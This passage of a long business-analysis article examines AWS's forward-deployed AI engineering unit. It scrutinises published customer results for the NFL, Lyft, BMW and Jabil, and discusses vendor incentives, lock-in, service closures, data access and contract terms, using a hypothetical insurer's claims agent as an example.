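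Customers also ask for more as models improve. Garman says some workflows that agents once completed 20% of the time now succeed in more than 90% of cases, and that companies respond by extending them from five steps to thirty. Longer workflows are much less forgiving. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole task is:

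5 steps: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

30 steps: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

To complete 95% of the thirty-step tasks, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Until it is that reliable, someone has to work out where it fails and when it should hand a claim to a person. An agent that can also pay claims and order repairs needs more permissions than one that only reads reports, and someone has to grant those permissions however good the model is.

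The number of engineers needed therefore depends on how many each project requires, which is falling, and how many projects are worthwhile, which is rising. If each project needs half as many engineers but three times as many projects become worthwhile, total demand rises by half. Bresnahan and Greenstein's history suggests that the number of projects could keep growing for a long time, because organisations tended to invent their most valuable uses of computers only after years of automating simpler tasks.

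Even if that happens, the engineers may not work for the providers. *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts far more jobs for AI engineers in general than for forward-deployed engineers. The insurer would have good reason to hire some engineers of its own, who would still be there when the list of garages changed.

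## Do embedded engineers deliver, and what are the risks for customers?

Amazon's announcement of the AWS unit describes results at four customers: the National Football League (NFL), the ride-hailing company Lyft, BMW and Jabil. All four projects began before AWS formed the unit.

| Customer | Published result | Who measured it | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFL | Analysts approved 90% of an assistant's answers | The NFL's own analysts | Nothing |
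| Lyft | Average time to resolve a support request fell by 87% | Lyft | An earlier average, not stated |
| BMW | An agent found the cause of a fault in 85% of test cases | BMW and AWS | No measured baseline |
| Jabil | Factory staff solve problems faster | Jabil and AWS | No figures for before or after |

### The NFL's fantasy football assistant

Amazon quotes the NFL's chief information officer, who says the league "partnered with AWS FDE" on products including Fantasy AI and NFL IQ. Fantasy AI advises fans who play fantasy football, a game in which they pick real players for imaginary teams and score points when those players do well. NFL IQ lets fans explore the league's data. But the NFL's launch notice for Fantasy AI credits the Innovation Center with helping to build it, and NFL IQ was out by April 2026, when Kerravala (2026) wrote about it, before AWS formed the unit in June.

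*AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI*, Kazuya's transcript of a December 2025 talk by three of the people behind Fantasy AI, describes how they built it. AWS staff approached the NFL in June 2025, two months before the season. The league had an idea but no design. Its data had hundreds of fields whose meaning depended on the context. "Snaps", for example, could be a count of plays or a player's share of them. The engineers asked the league's analysts which statistics they used for which questions, and turned the answers into a dictionary that the agent used to decide what to look up. Fans could use the product after eight weeks.

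This is the same kind of work as finding the insurer's list of trusted garages. It shows that the engineers needed the analysts' knowledge, though they might have been able to get it without working in the same building.

The analysts went through thousands of possible questions before the launch. They approved an answer if it "passes the smell test", as the NFL's Mike Band put it, so the 90% measures how often the advice sounded reasonable to the league's own experts. Nobody reported whether fans who followed it won more often. Band also said that fans had asked 10,000 questions in the first month without an incident. That is only about 330 a day, and a poor tip would not have counted as an incident, because he was worried about answers outside fantasy football, such as betting advice.

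An approval rate of 90% may be good enough for a game, but if the insurer's handlers rejected its agent's decisions on one claim in ten, the agent would get 20,000 claims a year wrong.

The eight weeks are impressive, but a new customer would start without years of shared work. The two organisations had worked together on the league's statistics since 2017. According to AWS, they had also built a dashboard for fans in six weeks, with the team behind one of AWS's data products.

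### Lyft's 87%

Lyft first announced the 87% figure in February 2025, according to Reuters' *Ride-hailing platform Lyft ties up with Anthropic for AI-powered customer care* (2025). In December, Lyft (2025) gave the same figure for an "intent agent" that it had built with the Innovation Center. Drivers previously had to pick the right category from hundreds. Now a driver can write that her earnings are missing, and the agent already has a record of the rides she has just completed.

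Anthropic, whose Claude model Lyft uses, presents the 87% as a result of its own work with Lyft. Two vendors have therefore used the figure as a success story, and it has accompanied two descriptions of the product ten months apart. Amazon also applies it only to "driver support issues", while Lyft's figure covers customer service as a whole.

Lyft does not give the average before or after, or say which requests it covers. This matters because the assistant answers the most common questions and sends harder ones to people, as Lyft explained in its first announcement. Suppose that, before the assistant, 80% of requests were easy and took 20 minutes, and 20% were hard and took two hours:

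old average: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40 minutes

If the assistant now handles the easy requests in 5.2 minutes, Lyft could compare that with the old average and report a reduction of 87%. But easy requests would have become only 74% faster, and with the hard ones included, the improvement would be much smaller:

new average: 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 120 ≈ 28 minutes, a reduction of 30%

Lyft may well have compared equivalent figures, in which case the improvement is very large. It also reports that more than half of requests now take under three minutes, which is easier to interpret. The average also depends on what counts as "resolved." All Global News' *Lyft's AI Customer Assistant Powered by Anthropic's Claude*, an anonymous and therefore weak source, says an issue counts as resolved when the customer confirms this to the chatbot. If so, the average might leave out drivers who gave up and closed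 the app.

### BMW and Jabil

Amazon says its engineers worked with BMW "to reduce service disruptions across 23 million connected vehicles". *Innovating at speed* (Wildgruber, Kohl and colleagues, 2025), the article behind this claim, describes something more limited, an agent that helps BMW's engineers find out why a digital service, such as unlocking a car by phone, has stopped working.

To demonstrate the agent, the team changed a network setting in a test environment so that a tester could no longer unlock her car. An engineer described the problem to the agent, which looked up the systems the app depends on, searched their logs and recent configuration changes, and ranked the likely causes, with the correct one first. This took minutes. According to the article, it "could have taken" hours by hand, but nobody seems to have timed a person on the same fault.

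The 85% also comes from test cases, and the article does not give the number of cases. If the agent got 17 out of 20 right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. With 170 out of 200, the range would be about 79% to 90%. PYMNTS's *BMW’s AI Runs 16 Billion Daily Requests and 600 Use Cases* later repeated the figure but dropped the word "test", giving it as 85% "of cases". Engineers call on the agent only after something has failed, so it may have shortened real disruptions at BMW but could not have prevented them.

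For the Jabil assistant that Amazon mentions in its announcement, AWS reports only that it reduced troubleshooting time "significantly" and made diagnoses more accurate. The figures in the Jabil case study are for other projects. AWS says that automating manual work on factory applications cut data processing times by 74% and deployment times by 67–83%, and that Jabil saved 23% by switching to a cheaper AWS pricing option.

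AWS has published even less about its newer work with robots. In the interview at re:Invent 2026 that Stevens reports, Simoneau described this work but named no customers and gave no results.

### Why good examples are not enough

OpenAI's work at BBVA, unlike the AWS examples, has a stated accuracy from both before and after an engineer got involved. But the difference doesn't show how much the engineer added, because accuracy might have improved anyway. The bank's staff might have found the engineer's new design themselves a few months later, read about it, or learned it from a consultant on a video call, and models were also improving quickly.

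Vendors also choose whom they work with. AWS wants customers that have finished experimenting, and DeployCo started with companies that already knew OpenAI well. Such customers are more likely than most to succeed, with or without outside help.

They then choose which projects to publicise. Amazon says the Innovation Center's engineers have worked on "thousands of customer solutions". If only 1% of 2,000 projects had gone very well, AWS would still have 20 success stories.

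The NFL project shows that AWS can deliver quickly, but speed, Vasquez's main measure of success, doesn't show whether a project benefits the customer. An insurer's agent that goes live on day 45 could refuse valid claims, while one that goes live on day 90 could save millions. A unit judged by speed also has a reason to prefer easy projects.

Two sources that depend less on the vendors don't settle the question either. *The GenAI Divide* found an advantage for outside vendors, but this can't be attributed to on-site engineers. Gartner offers only a forecast. It predicts that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon AI agents that vendors' forward-deployed engineers built for them, because costs will soar and the companies won't be able to develop the agents further on their own (Gibson, 2026, *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe*).

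Gartner's prediction is not evidence that the method fails. It is also hard to interpret, because a company that replaces a three-year-old agent with a better product has abandoned the agent but may have earned back its money many times over. Gartner has some reason to stress the dangers, since its customers pay it for advice on such purchases.

### A study that would test the method

AWS could test the effect of embedding fairly easily, because more customers want pods than it can supply. It could draw up a list of suitable projects and use a lottery to divide them into three groups:

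- The first group gets a pod that works at the customer's site.
- The second gets equally good engineers for the same number of days, but they work remotely.
- The third gets the cost of a pod in money, to spend on its own staff or a consultancy.

Comparing pods to getting no help would only show that six extra engineers are useful. Including the remote group would show whether the engineers' location matters, and including the third group would show whether they have to come from the vendor.

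The researchers would decide in advance what to measure a year later. For the insurer, they could measure the cost of settling a claim, the share of wrong decisions, whether handlers still use the agent, and whether the insurer's own engineers can add a new rule without help. They would count every project in the group it was assigned to, even if the customer abandoned it.

If half of the remote projects were still in use after a year and on-site work raised that share to 70%, the study would need about 93 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would need about 280 projects in total, which a unit of 2,000 people might complete in a few months. If on-site work raised the share only to 60%, each group would need nearly 390 projects.

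AWS may not want to run such a test, since remote engineers might do as well as embedded ones. It could still publish the results of every project that began in a given quarter, including the failures.

### Who chooses the design?

An engineer employed by AWS decides how much computing the insurer will buy from AWS. Suppose half of the insurer's 200,000 annual claims are for windscreen repairs at trusted garages. A few lines of ordinary code could check each garage against a list and approve these claims for almost nothing. Sending every claim through an AI model at $0.60 each would cost the insurer $120,000 a year, compared with $60,000 if the engineer used the model only for the other half. The extra $60,000 would go to AWS, and the insurer's staff may not realise that there was a choice.

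This can happen without any dishonesty, because the engineer knows her employer's products best and will think of them first. Orosz describes the FDE's job as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering, so looking for further sales may be part of the job. The NFL's assistant runs on AWS's computers, gets its models through AWS's Bedrock service, and stores its memory with AWS.

However, the engineers who built the NFL's assistant made it cheaper to run. Their dictionary cut the agent's initial token use by 70%, because they no longer sent it long descriptions of every statistic. They cut costs by another 45% by storing material the agent would need again. AWS gave up some revenue per question, perhaps because a product that costs too much to run won't last. A fixed price also encourages simple designs, since the pod has to finish on time.

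These incentives help most when waste is obvious. They give an AWS engineer no reason to mention that a competitor's database would suit the insurer better. The insurer can ask for a second design with estimated running costs and pay an independent architect for a few days to compare the two.

### Lock-in and the New York police

In 2017, the New York Police Department had trouble leaving Palantir even though it owned all its data. It had used Palantir's software to look for connections between people and crimes in arrest records, licence-plate readings, parking tickets and other data. That June, BuzzFeed News reported that the department was replacing Palantir with a new system and wanted to keep the analysis it had done with Palantir's software.

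The dispute was about the analysis that the software had produced from police records, not the records themselves. The department had asked several times for the full analysis in a standard format that the new system could read, but believed that Palantir had not provided it.

For example, a police department might have an arrest record, a plate reading and a parking ticket in three databases. An analyst using Palantir's software establishes that all three belong to the same man and that he shares a car with a suspect in another case. If the department stops using the software and keeps only the original records, someone has to discover those connections again. An export containing "object 417 is linked to object 92" is not much better unless it also includes what the objects are and what kind of link connects them.

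A vendor may have good reason to be careful, since fully explaining its format could show competitors how the software works. But the customer paid for the analysis and has little bargaining power once it has said it is leaving.

The insurer would face the same problem with its claims agent. The claims are in its old systems, but the pod's work consists of the matched customer records, the rule about garages, the tests, and the instructions for when the agent should ask a person. If moving that work to another supplier would cost $600,000, the current supplier could charge up to $200,000 a year more than a competitor, and the insurer would still not save money over three years by switching.

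AWS replies that customers leave an engagement self-sufficient, with a map of their data that they can export. Such an export would have helped the New York police. But the insurer may still need AWS's services to run its agent, even if it no longer needs AWS's engineers. Jabil's chief information officer says the company puts "nearly all" its generative AI applications on AWS, and Jabil plans to move most of its other business applications there too.

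Good design can make it easier for a customer to leave a vendor. The NFL's team kept the data-fetching code separate from the agent so that other agents could use that code later. It also chose an open-source framework that works with several models. A company that builds everything itself still depends on the few employees who understand the system.

### When the vendor changes its mind

A customer may also have to move when it would rather stay. On June 30, 2026, the day AWS announced the unit, it also announced that it would close several services to new customers (Classmethod, 2026). These included Amazon Q Business, which Jabil's assistant ran on, and Bedrock Agents, which BMW's agent ran on. Amazon cited both projects as proof of its engineers' experience, but AWS no longer wanted to develop the products they had used.

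Neither customer lost its system. AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change* says existing customers will get bug fixes and security updates but no new features, and recommends that they move to Amazon Quick. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* also directs customers to a newer service.

A customer moving from Q Business to Quick can connect its existing index of documents, but the rules that block certain topics and the small apps that employees have built don't transfer. Some of those apps use forms that Quick can't yet reproduce. In some set-ups, every Quick user automatically gets access to the connected documents, and the customer has to write scripts to restore the old restrictions. If the insurer missed that step, any employee might be able to read medical reports.

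The original engineers would be useful at this point, but they left after 45 days. The insurer has to use its own staff or pay someone who does not know the system.

### Strangers with access to the data

Amazon promises isolated hardware and encryption, and says that customers' data "never leaves the customer's governance framework". These measures protect a customer, such as an insurer, against hackers and other users of the same cloud. They do less to limit what an engineer with authorized access can see. If the insurer's AI agent rejects a whiplash claim and nobody knows why, the engineer may need to open the file and read about the driver's injuries.

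The insurer can reduce this risk without stopping the work. The pod can build the system with invented claims, or with real ones after the insurer removes names and diagnoses. When an engineer has to see a real file, one of the insurer's employees can open it with her, or she can get a personal account that records what she reads and expires when the engagement ends. These precautions slow the pod down, so the insurer should allow for them when it plans the 45 days.

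Business secrets are harder to protect because an engineer remembers them. She learns which claims the insurer finds hard to check for fraud, how much it pays garages, and where it loses money. Two months later she may be working for a competitor. Customers accept the same risk with consultants, whose contracts usually forbid them to reveal what they have learned. But vendors and their partners say openly that they hope to reuse lessons from one customer at the next, so the contract has to distinguish between a general tool for matching records and the insurer's own fraud rules.

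Investment firms own part of the new companies DeployCo and Ode. A customer should find out whether those investors also own one of its competitors, and what information the investors can get about its project.

### Skills that leave with the pod

Amazon responds to the worry about departing staff by saying that "domain expertise lives in the customer's code". The NFL's dictionary, for example, records analysts' knowledge of which statistics to use in a form that an agent can consult, and that knowledge will remain if an analyst resigns.

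Code records decisions better than the reasons for them. Suppose the pod lets the agent make windscreen payments of up to $800 on its own. A year later, glass prices have risen and the agent sends most claims to a handler. The insurer's engineers can see the $800 limit, but they may not know why the pod chose it. They can safely change it if it was just a round number, but not if it was meant to prevent fraud or satisfy a regulator.

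Jabil put its technical and other staff through AWS's courses instead of hiring new people, and one of its executives says the transformation would have taken much longer otherwise. But that programme lasted for years, much longer than the 45 days a pod has.

Gartner advises customers to carry out the exit plan they agreed at the start and not to extend the engagement, even if their own teams aren't ready. This is good advice if the plan included enough training. If it didn't, the insurer will have an agent nobody can repair once the pod leaves on schedule. A trial some weeks before the end would reveal the problem in time to fix it. The insurer's engineers would add a garage, replace the AI model and recover from a simulated failure while the pod watched silently.

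### Consultants under a new title?

Gartner uses the term "FDE washing" for selling consulting as forward-deployed engineering. Its analyst Mukul Saha says some providers charge premium fees without the skills to justify them. Gartner also predicts that through 2028, fewer than 20% of engagements will turn customers' recurring needs into features of the vendor's main product. If so, most engagements will not do what made Palantir's practice more than consulting.

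AWS is partly open to this charge because the unit grew out of its consulting business. But AWS does sometimes learn from customers. Jabil, an early user of Q Business, asked for its assistant to work in several languages because it has factories around the world. AWS later stopped developing Q Business, so it is unclear how much Jabil gained from the suggestion.

The engineers' title matters to the insurer only if it raises the price. If the agent settles claims faster and saves more than it costs, a relabelled consultant has done the job well. For work that needs detailed knowledge of AWS's services, or changes to them, an engineer from AWS is probably worth more than a consultant. Saha's firm thinks an ordinary services company could often do the work for less once the insurer knows exactly what it wants built. The insurer could therefore hire a pod for the first agent and ask for competing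 bids for the next five.

If embedded engineering is a form of consulting, as sceptics say, customers have the advantage of experience, because companies have bought consulting for decades and their lawyers know what usually goes wrong.

### What to ask for in the contract

Gartner recommends settling deliverables, training, intellectual property and exit before signing. It also wants one executive to be responsible for the business result and not only for the budget. For the claims agent, the insurer could ask for these terms:

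- **A measured baseline.** Both sides record how long windscreen claims take, what they cost and how many decisions are wrong before the pod starts.
- **Payment after the launch.** The insurer keeps back part of the fee, perhaps 30%, until the agent has met agreed targets for six months.
- **A running-cost estimate.** AWS states the expected cost per claim and pays for a redesign if the real cost is much higher.
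- **A complete export.** The insurer owns the data, the map, the agent's instructions, the tests, the logs and any analysis the system produces. AWS delivers all of it in open formats, with an explanation of what every field and link means.
- **A trial of the exit.** Before the final payment, someone outside the pod loads the export into another system and shows that it works.
- **Limits on people and reuse.** The contract names who may see which data, ends their access on a fixed date, and lists what AWS and its partners may use for other customers.
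- **Help if a service closes.** AWS gives at least two years' notice and pays for some of the work of moving the agent.
- **Repairs.** The engineers who built the system remain available for some months, at an agreed price.

A regional insurer probably won't get all of this from AWS, which has more potential customers than it can serve. The export and its trial are worth the most effort, because the insurer can negotiate them easily before it signs. The New York police asked Palantir for their analysis only after they had decided to leave.
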